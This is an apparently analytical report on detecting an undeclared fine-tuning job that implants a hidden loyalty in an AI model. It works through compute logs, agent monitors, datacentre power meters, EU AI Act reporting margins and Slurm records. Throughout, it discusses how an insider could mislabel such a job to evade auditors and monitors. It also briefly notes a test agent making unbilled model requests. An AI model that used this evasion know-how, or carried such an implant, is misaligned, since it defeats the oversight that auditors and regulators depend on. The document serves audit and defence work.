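The reference job would look routine in the records of a developer like the Allen Institute. Three of the final post-training runs for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter models took 167, 225 and 286 GPU-hours, and each was the last of many attempts. If the preference-training experiments were as large on average as the four final preference-training runs, the institute ran more than 130 of them. The version of the job 100 times as large would also look routine, since it would use 14,000 GPU-hours and each of the two mid-training runs for the 32-billion-parameter model used about 14,500.

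An implant in one of the institute's own models would be smaller still. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on the reference job's data would take about 11 GPU-hours, while its ordinary instruction training took 647. If someone started that instruction training on several hundred chips and stopped it after a few minutes because of a mistake, the aborted run would leave a larger entry in the compute records than the implant.

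A false label would again leave no compute unaccounted for. An engineer would be safer calling the implant an ablation than an evaluation, because many ablations train a model and save the result. Evaluations don't need to produce new weights, so a saved checkpoint would look odd. However, engineers normally discard the weights from an ablation, whereas the implanted weights must end up in the released model.

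Even the training data might not reveal the job, because safety researchers train models with hidden behaviours on purpose, as Marks and colleagues did at Anthropic. Safety work also uses enough compute to hide such a job. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that it took about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. An auditor who found a dataset full of disloyal conversations would have to find out which project it belonged to and what happened to the model.

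An auditor could look at every run if there were few enough. At half an hour each, the 813 development runs in Morrison and colleagues' 2025 account would take one person about ten working weeks. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would be enough for 2.7 million runs of the same average size. Its experiments were probably larger and therefore fewer, but even if they averaged 100 times that size, there would be 27,000 of them.

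### AI agents that run the experiments

The number of experiments is probably rising quickly, because AI systems now carry out much of the research. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (programs in which a model works through a task in many steps) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic published this figure in a September post, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The reported figures don't include how many training jobs the agents started. If each agent started one a week, they would add about 1.6 million entries a year to the logs.

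The compute available for experiments is growing as well. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, though that includes compute for serving customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will eventually devote 35% of its compute to experiments run by AI researchers and another 20% to synthetic data. Both kinds of work are hard to predict from outside the company.

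On the other hand, agents leave better records than people do. A human engineer can submit a job with a vague name and never write down the reason for it. An agent typically receives written instructions, and a transcript can preserve them along with every command the agent issues. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks all the agents' actions on the platform before they take effect. The company analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. An auditor could use such transcripts to check whether a job labelled as an ablation was part of a real experiment.

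Human reviewers at Anthropic see about 50 cases a week, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had already become the bottleneck for code. More complete records therefore help only as far as an AI monitor can recognise an implant. Anthropic's system is reportedly meant to catch immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. An authorised employee who asks an agent to fine-tune a model for a plausible-sounding experiment poses a different problem, and there are no published results on how often a monitor would notice.

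He could also start the job by hand instead of using the agents, but that may become riskier as fewer people work that way. Anthropic rates more than 90% of its AI research and development as work in which AI at least collaborates with humans. If training jobs followed the same pattern, a log of 100,000 jobs would contain fewer than 10,000 with little or no AI involvement, and an auditor could start with those. This assumption is rough because Anthropic measured the share from Slack messages and other internal documents, not job logs.

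For an employee acting alone, the better records probably outweigh the extra cover, provided the company keeps the records and he can't alter them. The reverse is probably true for a company's leaders, who could hide a job among the same small jobs and could also exempt a project from monitoring or decide which transcripts an auditor sees. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company with access to systems and data comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If that access included both the scheduler's log and the transcripts, an evaluator could look for logged training jobs that no transcript explains.

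## Colossus 2: what electricity records can show

The developer supplies both the scheduler's log and the agents' transcripts, but an outsider can measure electricity. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) suggests that a verifier could clamp a meter onto the input cable of an existing data centre and secure the meter against tampering. An auditor who distrusts the log could therefore use energy records, if they are detailed enough to reveal a job as small as implanting a hidden loyalty.

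Colossus 2 is a useful test of that because of its size. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power, the capacity for computing hardware excluding cooling, at about 946 megawatts in November 2026. Only one data centre that Epoch tracks is larger. The figure is an outside estimate, and about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

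### The reference job in kilowatt-hours

An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add to that. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the other computing equipment, a factor based on a newer Nvidia server. It then multiplies by 1.2 or 1.4 for cooling and power conversion, depending on the operator. Using 1.2, an H100 at its limit accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts. Chips rarely stay at their limit for a whole job, so 1 to 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable range.

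At that rate, the reference job's 140 GPU-hours use 140 to 200 kilowatt-hours. The computers at Colossus 2 use that much in under a second when running at full capacity. The comparisons below use 170 kilowatt-hours for one reference job.

### How accurate the site meter is

The most accurate classes of electricity meter in the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Electricity metering equipment* (2020) are 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S. The number is the percentage by which a reading may be wrong under standard conditions. Colossus 2 at full capacity uses about 22,700 megawatt-hours a day. A class 0.2S meter could misstate that daily total by 45 megawatt-hours, as much electricity as 270 reference jobs use.

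The class is the maximum error, so the standard error is smaller. If every error within that limit is equally likely, the standard error is 0.2% divided by √3, or about 0.12%. The detection limit, at 3.3 standard errors, is then 0.38% of the day's energy. That is 86 megawatt-hours, or the energy used by about 510 reference jobs.

Real installations are somewhat less accurate. A large current usually reaches the meter through a transformer that scales it down, and the Estonian edition of the standard, EVS (2021), refers to separate accuracy classes for these transformers. If the transformer is also accurate to 0.2%, the detection limit rises to about 122 megawatt-hours. Accuracy also depends on the load. Older mechanical meters become less accurate at low load and when the current's waveform is distorted, according to *Frequently asked questions* (2021) by Clipsal, a maker of electrical equipment.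 Training makes the current change quickly, about once a second, and the IEC added a test for fast changes to its standard only in 2020.

Even so, 0.2% is much better than the 1% assumed earlier for GPU-hours. The meter is the most accurate part of an energy balance, and most of the error comes from the other quantities the auditor has to know.

The auditor first needs to know every source of power at the site. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, connected Colossus 2 to its grid in late 2026 (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). The site already had gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators have permitted 41 with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The utility's meter doesn't record what the turbines supply. One average turbine missing from the auditor's list could provide 700 megawatt-hours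 a day, enough for 4,100 reference jobs. Keeping the list current would also take work. Campaigners complained about 27 turbines in February, and by July the company had reportedly agreed to remove 69.

Batteries create a stocktaking problem like the one at a nuclear plant, because the auditor has to estimate how much energy they hold at the start and end of each period. SpaceX plans to install 3.3 gigawatt-hours of storage, according to *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. An error of 1% of that capacity would be 33 megawatt-hours. Batteries also return less energy than they take in, and if a full cycle wasted 10%, the loss would equal the energy used by 1,900 reference jobs.

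Cooling takes more electricity on hot days, which raises a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its computers use. Epoch's *Methodology* cites an average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 megawatts or more, and 1.09 for Google's. If PUE rose from 1.35 to 1.36 at Colossus 2, cooling would use an extra 227 megawatt-hours a day, as much as 1,300 reference jobs use.

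The site also has several users. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) names Anthropic and the coding company Cursor alongside SpaceX's own AI business. An auditor of any one user would need meters inside the site to separate that user's electricity from the others'.

### From the site to the rack

Meters closer to the chips cover less unrelated load. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which Epoch AI cites, describes two clusters of 110,000 GPUs and one of at least 220,000. Epoch estimates that the first cluster has the computing capacity of 278,000 H100s, so each GPU has the capacity of about 2.5 H100s. At the same utilization, the reference job would take about 55 GPU-hours on this hardware. It could run in about an hour and a half on 36 GPUs, half of a standard 72-GPU Nvidia rack.

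The table compares meters at different levels, assuming class 0.2S meters for the two largest loads and class 0.5S meters for the rows and racks. Each job size is the number of GPUs an undeclared job would have to occupy for the whole measurement period. The "meter alone" column assumes the auditor knows exactly how much power everything else should draw. The last column assumes the auditor's estimate of that power has a standard error of 1%, which is optimistic for the larger loads, since Meta's throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

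| Level | GPUs | Power at full load | Ordinary causes of variation | Smallest visible job, meter alone | Smallest visible job, 1% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 440,000 | 946 MW | Cooling, batteries, customer demand | 1,700 GPUs | 14,500 GPUs |
| First cluster | 110,000 | 239 MW | Cooling, runs that start or crash | 420 GPUs | 3,600 GPUs |
| Row of ten racks | 720 | 1.4 MW | Slow or overheated chips | 7 GPUs | 25 GPUs |
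| One rack | 72 | 140 kW | Pauses while chips exchange data | 1 GPU | 3 GPUs |

A job on 36 GPUs adds about 0.008% to the load of the whole site and 0.03% to that of the first cluster, which would be too little to notice at either meter. It accounts for 5% of the power used by a row of ten racks, which would be just enough to notice, and half the power used by its own rack.

Even there, the auditor has to know what the rack was scheduled to do. An extra 70 kilowatts for an hour and a half is hard to explain if the rack was scheduled to be idle, but she would expect a similar reading if half the rack was scheduled for an evaluation or another training job.

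The variation within a rack is also larger than the 1% in the table before the meter averages it. Kimpson and colleagues describe training as a cycle of about a second in which power drops by roughly 30% while the chips exchange results. These drops average out over an hour, so they have little effect on a total. Faults are a bigger problem because a degraded component can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, and the power may change with it.

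### The sensors inside the GPUs

Each GPU has its own power sensor. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and checked the sensors on some of them against an external meter. Nvidia documented an error of no more than 5 watts, but the actual error was usually within 5% of the reading, or about 35 watts on an H100 at full power. Each card's error is systematic. The errors may cancel across thousands of cards, but Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed.

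The sensors also have gaps. On the A100 and H100, the reading meant to give instantaneous power covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. In one test, readings for the same short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which moments the sensor sampled. Over a job of an hour and a half, these errors should mostly average out. *PowerSensor3* (2025) gives an update rate of about ten readings per second for Nvidia GPUs, so such a job would produce about 50,000 readings per chip.

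With an error of 5%, GPU sensors can tell a busy chip from an idle one, so they could easily reveal the reference job if someone expected those chips to be idle. However, the readings reach the auditor through software on the developer's own machines, so they lack the independence that made electricity records attractive. The utility's meter is the hardest for a developer to alter, but the undeclared job has to occupy thousands of GPUs before it shows up there. To get both independence and detail, an auditor would have to fit her own meters to about 6,100 racks at Colossus 2.

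### The same energy can mean different amounts of computing

Even with perfect energy figures for every rack, she would still have to convert them into computing work to compare them with the declared runs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), also by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, measures the energy per operation of an A100 while changing one factor at a time. Repeat measurements on three more cards of the same model agreed to within 2% to 3%, which is good for a laboratory test. At Colossus 2, however, a 2% error in energy per operation would amount to about 450 megawatt-hours a day, as much energy as 2,700 reference jobs use.

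Differences between types of hardware are far larger. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 needs about 850 watts of IT power for the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists Huawei's Horinger data centre as having the capacity of 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts, or 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent. The reference job would use about 120 kilowatt-hours at Colossus 2 and 290 at Horinger, before cooling. An auditor who knows which chips are in which building can correct for most of this difference, but has to make further assumptions if a site has several generations of hardware.

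The amount of computation a chip does per unit of energy also depends on the number format, because a chip working at double speed in 8-bit arithmetic doesn't draw twice the power. The energy record doesn't show which format a job used.

Idle chips still use energy. In their simulation, Kimpson and colleagues use illustrative values of a constant 250 watts for each accelerator board, plus up to 850 watts for its work. At those values, an idle rack of 72 boards would draw 18 kilowatts and use as much energy as the reference job in nine or ten hours.

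Inference, the work of answering users' requests, is the hardest part to predict because it follows demand. If a third of Colossus 2 served customers and their requests used 10% more power than expected for one hour, the extra energy would equal 185 reference jobs. In the simulation, inference also draws less power on average than training, so an undeclared fine-tuning job that takes over chips from inference adds only the difference to the reading. If inference drew 60% as much power as training, the reference job would add about 70 kilowatt-hours instead of 170.

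An energy balance is therefore usually coarser than a balance in GPU-hours, and never finer. Kimpson and colleagues say that total energy only weakly bounds the amount of computing when an operator is trying to mislead the verifier.

### Large runs and whole clusters

Energy records are more useful for checking whether a developer has left out a large workload. With a 1% uncertainty, the site meter at Colossus 2 could detect an undeclared load of about 31 megawatts or more. A run on 40,000 H100s, the low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, would draw about 40 megawatts before cooling, which is enough to detect. A run on the 16,384 chips used for Llama 3.1 405B would draw only about 16 megawatts, so even an entire frontier run from 2024 could escape notice on a site this large. A meter on the first cluster alone would detect that run, because it would use 7% of the cluster's power.

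The rhythm of a data centre's power use can reveal a training run that the total doesn't. In a large run, thousands of chips compute and pause together, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector that tracks the rhythm as it drifts. When the operator made no attempt to hide training runs, it found at least 96% of them from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

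The result comes from simulated data, because the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. In the simulation, the training run made up 90% of the computing load, and four small fine-tuning jobs in the background made up 1.25% each. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that jobs like these would not trigger it. At Colossus 2, 1.25% would be about 5,500 GPUs, 150 times as many as the reference job needs. The detector can also mistake other regular work for training, possibly including large batches of evaluations.

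Proposals for international AI agreements also use energy data to answer similarly large questions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests comparing energy consumption at known data centres with reported levels to find unauthorised training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips without enough power cannot be part of a large run, so power readings could confirm that a cluster is switched off. Inspectors would also need to know about any on-site generators.

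A rough version of this check works without a meter, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Colossus 2 started up in January 2026, and Musk spoke of a gigawatt of capacity. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that satellite images showed enough cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts.

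## The EU AI Act: error margins written into compute reporting

A regulator can require developers to report their compute and energy use instead of metering it. The EU AI Act does this for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is the model's provider. The reports help officials identify the largest models, but the rules allow errors tens of thousands of times the size of the reference job.

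### What the figures are for

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of harm to society as a whole. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose at all. (The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after these, which is probably an error and not a revision.) The reference job takes 2×10^20 FLOP, 1/500 of the lower figure and 1/50,000 of the higher one.

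A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate it before pretraining starts. The notified figure may therefore be a forecast, which can't include an unplanned fine-tuning job run months later.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the current figure captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. Moving the threshold would change which models get scrutiny but would not affect the search for a small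 implant.

### The 30% margin

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. The European Commission allows this because precise estimates can be difficult, for example when training hasn't finished. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

For a model trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3.1 405B, a 30% margin is 1.14×10^25 FLOP, or 57,000 reference jobs. The true figure could be between 2.7×10^25 and 4.9×10^25 FLOP. The margin alone exceeds the 10^25 threshold, so the compute for a second model large enough to count as a systemic risk would fit within it.

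If every error within the margin is equally likely, the standard error is 30% divided by √3, or about 17%. That is closer to the 25% the IAEA expects at nuclear waste stores than to the 1% it expects at reprocessing plants. The detection limit would be 57% of the reported compute, or about 108,000 reference jobs.

Such errors can easily arise from assumptions about utilization. In one worked example, the Commission assumes 50% utilization for a small language model that trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, and estimates 6.5×10^23 FLOP. At 41%, the utilization Meta reported for most of Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining, the estimate would be 5.4×10^23. Either estimate would be acceptable, because they are within 30% of each other.

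The margin is reasonable for sorting models by size, because it matters only near the threshold. A model of 3.8×10^25 FLOP is above the threshold at both ends of the range, but a provider that reports 9×10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17×10^25. Even then, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

A tighter margin would also cost money, because companies would need more rigorous bookkeeping. Erben and colleagues expect companies' internal compute estimates to be documented less formally than a regulator would require. They argue that regulators should concentrate on large uses of compute. In their view, even reporting 2×10^25 as 4×10^25 would be tolerable, because the thresholds increase by factors of ten.

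### What providers have to count

The European Commission also specifies which computing counts toward a model's total. For models near or above the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular everything that directly updates its parameters. The table gives the main cases.

| Computing | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Yes |
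| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | No |
| Training reward models, or the larger model that a smaller one learns from | No |
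| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Fine-tuning that implants a hidden loyalty in the released model belongs in the first row because it updates the parameters. If the developer's own model wrote the training conversations, the compute used to generate them also counts, including any drafts the attacker discarded. A provider that knew about the implant and reported honestly would have to include both.

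An engineer hiding the job would label it an evaluation or an ablation, neither of which the provider has to count. The false label would keep the job out of the reported figure even if everyone else at the company followed the rules. The same exclusions leave out most of the compute some developers use. At the Allen Institute, for example, development took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3.

The exclusions make sense for judging a model's capabilities. A failed experiment doesn't make the released model more powerful, and counting evaluations might discourage companies from running them. But an auditor trying to account for all of a cluster's compute would need a separate record of the excluded work.

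The item in the last row of the table can make two honest estimates differ widely. If a provider's utilization figure includes the extra operations from gradient checkpointing, its hardware estimate will be about a third higher than the one from the formula. The Commission has providers count every operation equally, whatever number format the chips use, which removes another source of confusion.

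### Rounding on the documentation form

Providers must also keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet this duty, and providers that sign it can use a standard form. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees the compute and energy entries only if it asks for them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the office may ask only for what it strictly needs for its work.

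The *Model Documentation Form* sets a minimum precision for each entry. The next table applies these minimums to Llama 3.1 405B. The energy entry assumes 1.2 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour.

| Entry | Significant figures | Value for Llama 3.1 405B | Largest rounding error | In reference jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 5×10^23 FLOP | 2,500 |
| Energy for training | 2 | 3.7×10^4 MWh | 500 MWh | 2,900 |
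| Training tokens | 2 | 1.6×10^13 | 5×10^11 tokens | 6,200 |
| Hardware time | 1 | 1×10^6 H100-days | 500,000 H100-days | 86,000 |

Even if a provider measured everything perfectly, rounding could hide the compute used for thousands of implants. National authorities get less detail than the AI Office. They see only the order of magnitude of training compute, such as 10^25, which could mean anything from one to ten times that amount.

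The energy entry isn't always a separate check on the compute entry, because a provider that doesn't know how much energy training used may estimate it from the computing resources. The two entries would then agree even if the compute was wrong, as would the energy and GPU-hours of BLOOM's final run. A provider that can't make an estimate because a cloud or hardware company hasn't supplied the necessary information may enter "N/A".

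One entry on the form, evidence of the model's authenticity, could reveal a change of any size. Providers are asked for this evidence where it is available, such as a secure hash of the released files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single weight changes the code. If someone implanted a loyalty after the provider recorded the hash, the altered files would not match it. But a hash recorded after the implant would confirm only that users received the altered model. If customers use the model over the internet, the provider can give a web address instead, which gives no information about the model's weights.

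### Modifying a model after its release

The European Commission also uses compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is 1.27×10^25 FLOP, or 63,000 reference jobs. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it may instead set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 17,000 reference jobs.

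Choosing a smaller model hardly changes the ratio. Pretraining and fine-tuning both need compute in proportion to the number of parameters, which is why the Commission made the criterion relative. The parameter count cancels out, so only the amount of text matters. A third of Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens is 5.2 trillion, or 64,000 times the 81 million tokens in the reference job. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. A modification of that model would need 74,000 times as many tokens as the reference job to meet the criterion.

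So someone could implant a loyalty in an open model and offer the result to European users without coming close to meeting the criterion. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A loyalty to a hostile state might well change the systemic risk, regardless of how much compute the training used. But the Commission would have to know about the loyalty to make that argument.

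The one-third criterion doesn't apply to the original provider. If its own staff fine-tune the model, before or after release, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, so an insider's implant doesn't create a new model to report. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date, and companies that sign the Commission's code keep earlier versions of it for ten years after the model goes on the market. An auditor could compare the versions, but adding 2×10^20 FLOP to Llama's 3.8×10^25 would leave the rounded figure unchanged. The written description of the training stages would be more likely to reveal the implant, if the people who updated it knew about the extra stage.

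### Comparing a developer's figures with each other

Erben and colleagues proposed that providers report both a hardware estimate and a parameter-based estimate. A large difference between them could indicate an error or an undercount. In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods differed by an average factor of about 1.4. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that difference would be enough compute for about 76,000 reference jobs.

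To reduce the effect of these differences, they suggested taking the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one. They rounded the remaining error up to 20% and proposed that, unless the regulator asks, providers needn't track in detail operations that together take less than 20% of the training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would exempt 38,000 reference jobs. It could also exempt all of Meta's ordinary fine-tuning, which Erben and colleagues guess took about 1% of the pretraining compute.

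The Commission didn't make the double estimate compulsory, but the AI Office could calculate both from a completed documentation form. With the rounded values for Llama 3.1 405B, 410 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens give

6 × 410 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 3.9×10^25 FLOP.

The hardware entry, at an assumed 41% utilization, gives

1 million days × 86,400 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.41 ≈ 3.5×10^25 FLOP.

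The agreement is good for estimates of this kind, and would reassure an official checking whether the model was above the threshold. The difference still equals about 22,000 reference jobs. Part of it comes from rounding. The form has no separate entry for utilization, so the official would have to take that figure from the provider's description of its method or guess it.

More precise entries wouldn't stop someone from deceiving the regulator, because both estimates use the developer's figures. If an attacker left a job out of the GPU-hours and its text out of the token count, the two estimates would still agree. Comparing them is much better at catching careless reporting, or a provider that understates one figure and forgets the other.

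Erben and colleagues' other proposals mostly target undeclared runs large enough to cross the threshold. Regulators could keep a register of big clusters, or require cloud companies to identify customers with access to a lot of compute. But the reference job costs about $280 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, and a register doesn't show what a cluster was used for. Regulators could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but a secret loyalty need not improve a model's test scores.

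Erben and colleagues' proposal for protected whistleblower channels is more useful here, because an employee who saw the training data could report it even if the job used very little compute. They also doubt that regulators could verify compute comprehensively without new laws or international agreements.

### Powers that don't depend on the margin

The European Commission doesn't have to rely on the reported totals. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, evaluating models and requiring providers to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers even if no discrepancy exceeds 30%.

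The AI Office began using them quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The office also opened separate tools for whistleblowers and for complaints.

The AI Office's power to request more information could matter more for detecting a small implant than more accurate compute totals. Signatories to the European Commission's code agree to supply information beyond the form if the office needs it for its work. The office could presumably ask about every fine-tuning job that started from a particular checkpoint and the data each job used. It would need a reason to ask, which a whistleblower's report could provide but a compute total with a 30% error margin probably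 would not.

Evaluating the model wouldn't require the compute records, but it could easily miss a narrow loyalty, as the questioning did in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

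## Job logs and GPU telemetry: finding single jobs instead of missing totals

A developer needs records of individual jobs to answer a regulator who asks about every fine-tuning job that started from a particular checkpoint, and a cluster's scheduler already keeps these records. An auditor can search them for a job that doesn't fit its description, instead of looking for a gap in a yearly total. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that do AI research, a monitor that followed individual runs detected an agent making about $0.06 worth of model requests that were never deducted from its budget.

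### What a scheduler records

Slurm is a widely used scheduler. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two Meta clusters that run on it, with 24,000 GPUs between them. Slurm's *sacct* command retrieves job records, and its manual, published by Slurm's developer, SchedMD, lists more than 100 fields that a record can contain. The table shows the fields an auditor would need most.

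| What the auditor wants to know | What Slurm can record | What she has to find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | User, group and account | Whether someone else used the login |
| Chips | Number of chips and names of the servers | How busy the chips were |
| Time | Submission, start, end and restarts | What happened in between |
| Code | The full command and the working directory | Which version of the code ran |
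| Inputs | Amount of data read | Which dataset and starting checkpoint |
| Outputs | Amount of data written, names of text output files | Which weights the job saved, and where they went |
| Purpose | Job name and a comment | Whether either is true |

A job's command sometimes includes the name of a dataset or checkpoint, but Slurm has no separate field for either. Slurm keeps a job's script only if an administrator has turned that option on. The auditor therefore also needs the code repository's history, the storage system's logs and any notes the researchers kept.

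Even the basic entries can mislead an auditor. When a hardware fault stops a job on Meta's clusters, the system restarts it under the same job number. By default, Slurm's accounting command shows only the latest record for each number, so an auditor who doesn't ask for duplicates will miss the hours before the restart. Some systems also don't measure how much data a job read or wrote, and Slurm then reports zero, so a zero doesn't prove that the job saved nothing.

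### Matching each job to its purpose

The auditor first assigns every hour of every chip to a job, a repair or an idle period. She then links each job to a project and a stated purpose, and checks that purpose against evidence that doesn't come from the person who submitted the job, such as the job's size, the data it read and the files it left behind.

A job's size alone can expose some false labels. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyses six months of records from two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory. On one of them, Kalos, evaluations made up 92.9% of about 20,000 GPU jobs but took only 0.8% of the GPU time. Even if all 2,416 of its chips were busy for the full six months, the average evaluation used less than 5 GPU-hours. The reference job takes about 440 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, the A100. If an engineer labelled it an evaluation,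 it would be more than 90 times the size of the average one.

That gap has probably narrowed since 2023, because evaluations have grown. In *Athanor* (2026), AI agents ran a four-day campaign of post-training experiments with 3,315 GPU-hours available, and evaluations used 22% of those hours. An auditor would have to compare each job with recent evaluations of similar models.

A job's GPU utilization is another clue to what it is doing. In a coding evaluation that the Shanghai researchers examined, the GPUs were generating answers only about half the time. The job spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and 19% testing the code that the model had written. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another cluster, where small jobs spent most of their time at low utilization and large training jobs kept their chips busy. A small job labelled as an evaluation would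 deserve a closer look if it kept its chips busy throughout. Low utilization doesn't rule out training, though, because some kinds of training also leave chips idle.

The amount of data a job writes may be the best sign of whether it was fine-tuning or evaluation. A full copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, and even a rank-16 LoRA adapter would take up one or two gigabytes. An evaluation mostly writes text, and a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each take up only a few megabytes.

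None of these checks exposes an implant labelled as an ablation, because it can look just like a real ablation. The auditor then has to review the remaining training jobs one by one. That would have been possible at Kalos, which ran only about 780 GPU jobs in six months apart from evaluations and pretraining. One person could review them in about ten weeks at half an hour each. The laboratory's other cluster, with slightly fewer chips, ran 664,000 GPU jobs in the same period, and reviewing all of those at the same rate would take more than 160 person-years.

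She also has to check jobs marked as failed or cancelled, because training software usually saves checkpoints along the way and these jobs may have left usable weights. About 40% of the laboratory's jobs failed, and the jobs that finished used only 20% to 30% of the GPU time.

### A balance for every rack and every day

So far the job has been somewhere in the log. To find one that isn't, the auditor still needs a balance, but the log lets her draw up a separate one for each part of the cluster. A standard rack of 72 GPUs provides

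72 × 24 = 1,728 GPU-hours

a day. With a standard error of 1%, or about 17 GPU-hours, the detection limit is about 57 GPU-hours. The reference job is two and a half times that size. In the annual balance of 10 million GPU-hours, it was more than 2,300 times too small.

The drawback is the number of balances. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 1,390 such racks, so the auditor would draw up about 507,000 balances a year. If 5% raise a false alarm, she would have to investigate about 25,000 a year, or 70 a day.

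She can reduce that with a stricter alarm threshold. To expect only one false alarm a year, she needs the chance of one in any single balance to be 1 in 507,000. If the errors are normally distributed, that puts the threshold at 4.61 standard errors, or 80 GPU-hours, instead of 1.645 standard errors, or 28. To keep the chance of missing a job at 5%, the job has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors, as before:

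detection limit = 4.61σ + 1.645σ ≈ 6.3σ ≈ 108 GPU-hours

So the reference job would still be large enough to find if it all ran in one rack on one day. But in the earlier example it ran on 128 H100s, which would fill most of two racks and add only 70 GPU-hours to each balance. Racks of 72 also usually hold newer chips than the H100, and on the GPUs at Colossus 2 the same job would take about 55 GPU-hours. The table shows the chance of an alarm in each case.

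| Alarm threshold | False alarms a year | 140 GPU-hours in one rack | 70 GPU-hours in each of two racks | 55 GPU-hours in one rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 GPU-hours | 25,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 94% |
| 53 GPU-hours | 500 | over 99% | 97% | 54% |
| 80 GPU-hours | 1 | over 99% | 49% | 8% |

Shorter balances would help with the newer chips. Over six hours, a rack provides 432 GPU-hours, so a 1% error is 4.3 GPU-hours. A job of 55 GPU-hours would then stand out even at a very strict threshold, as long as the error stayed at 1%.

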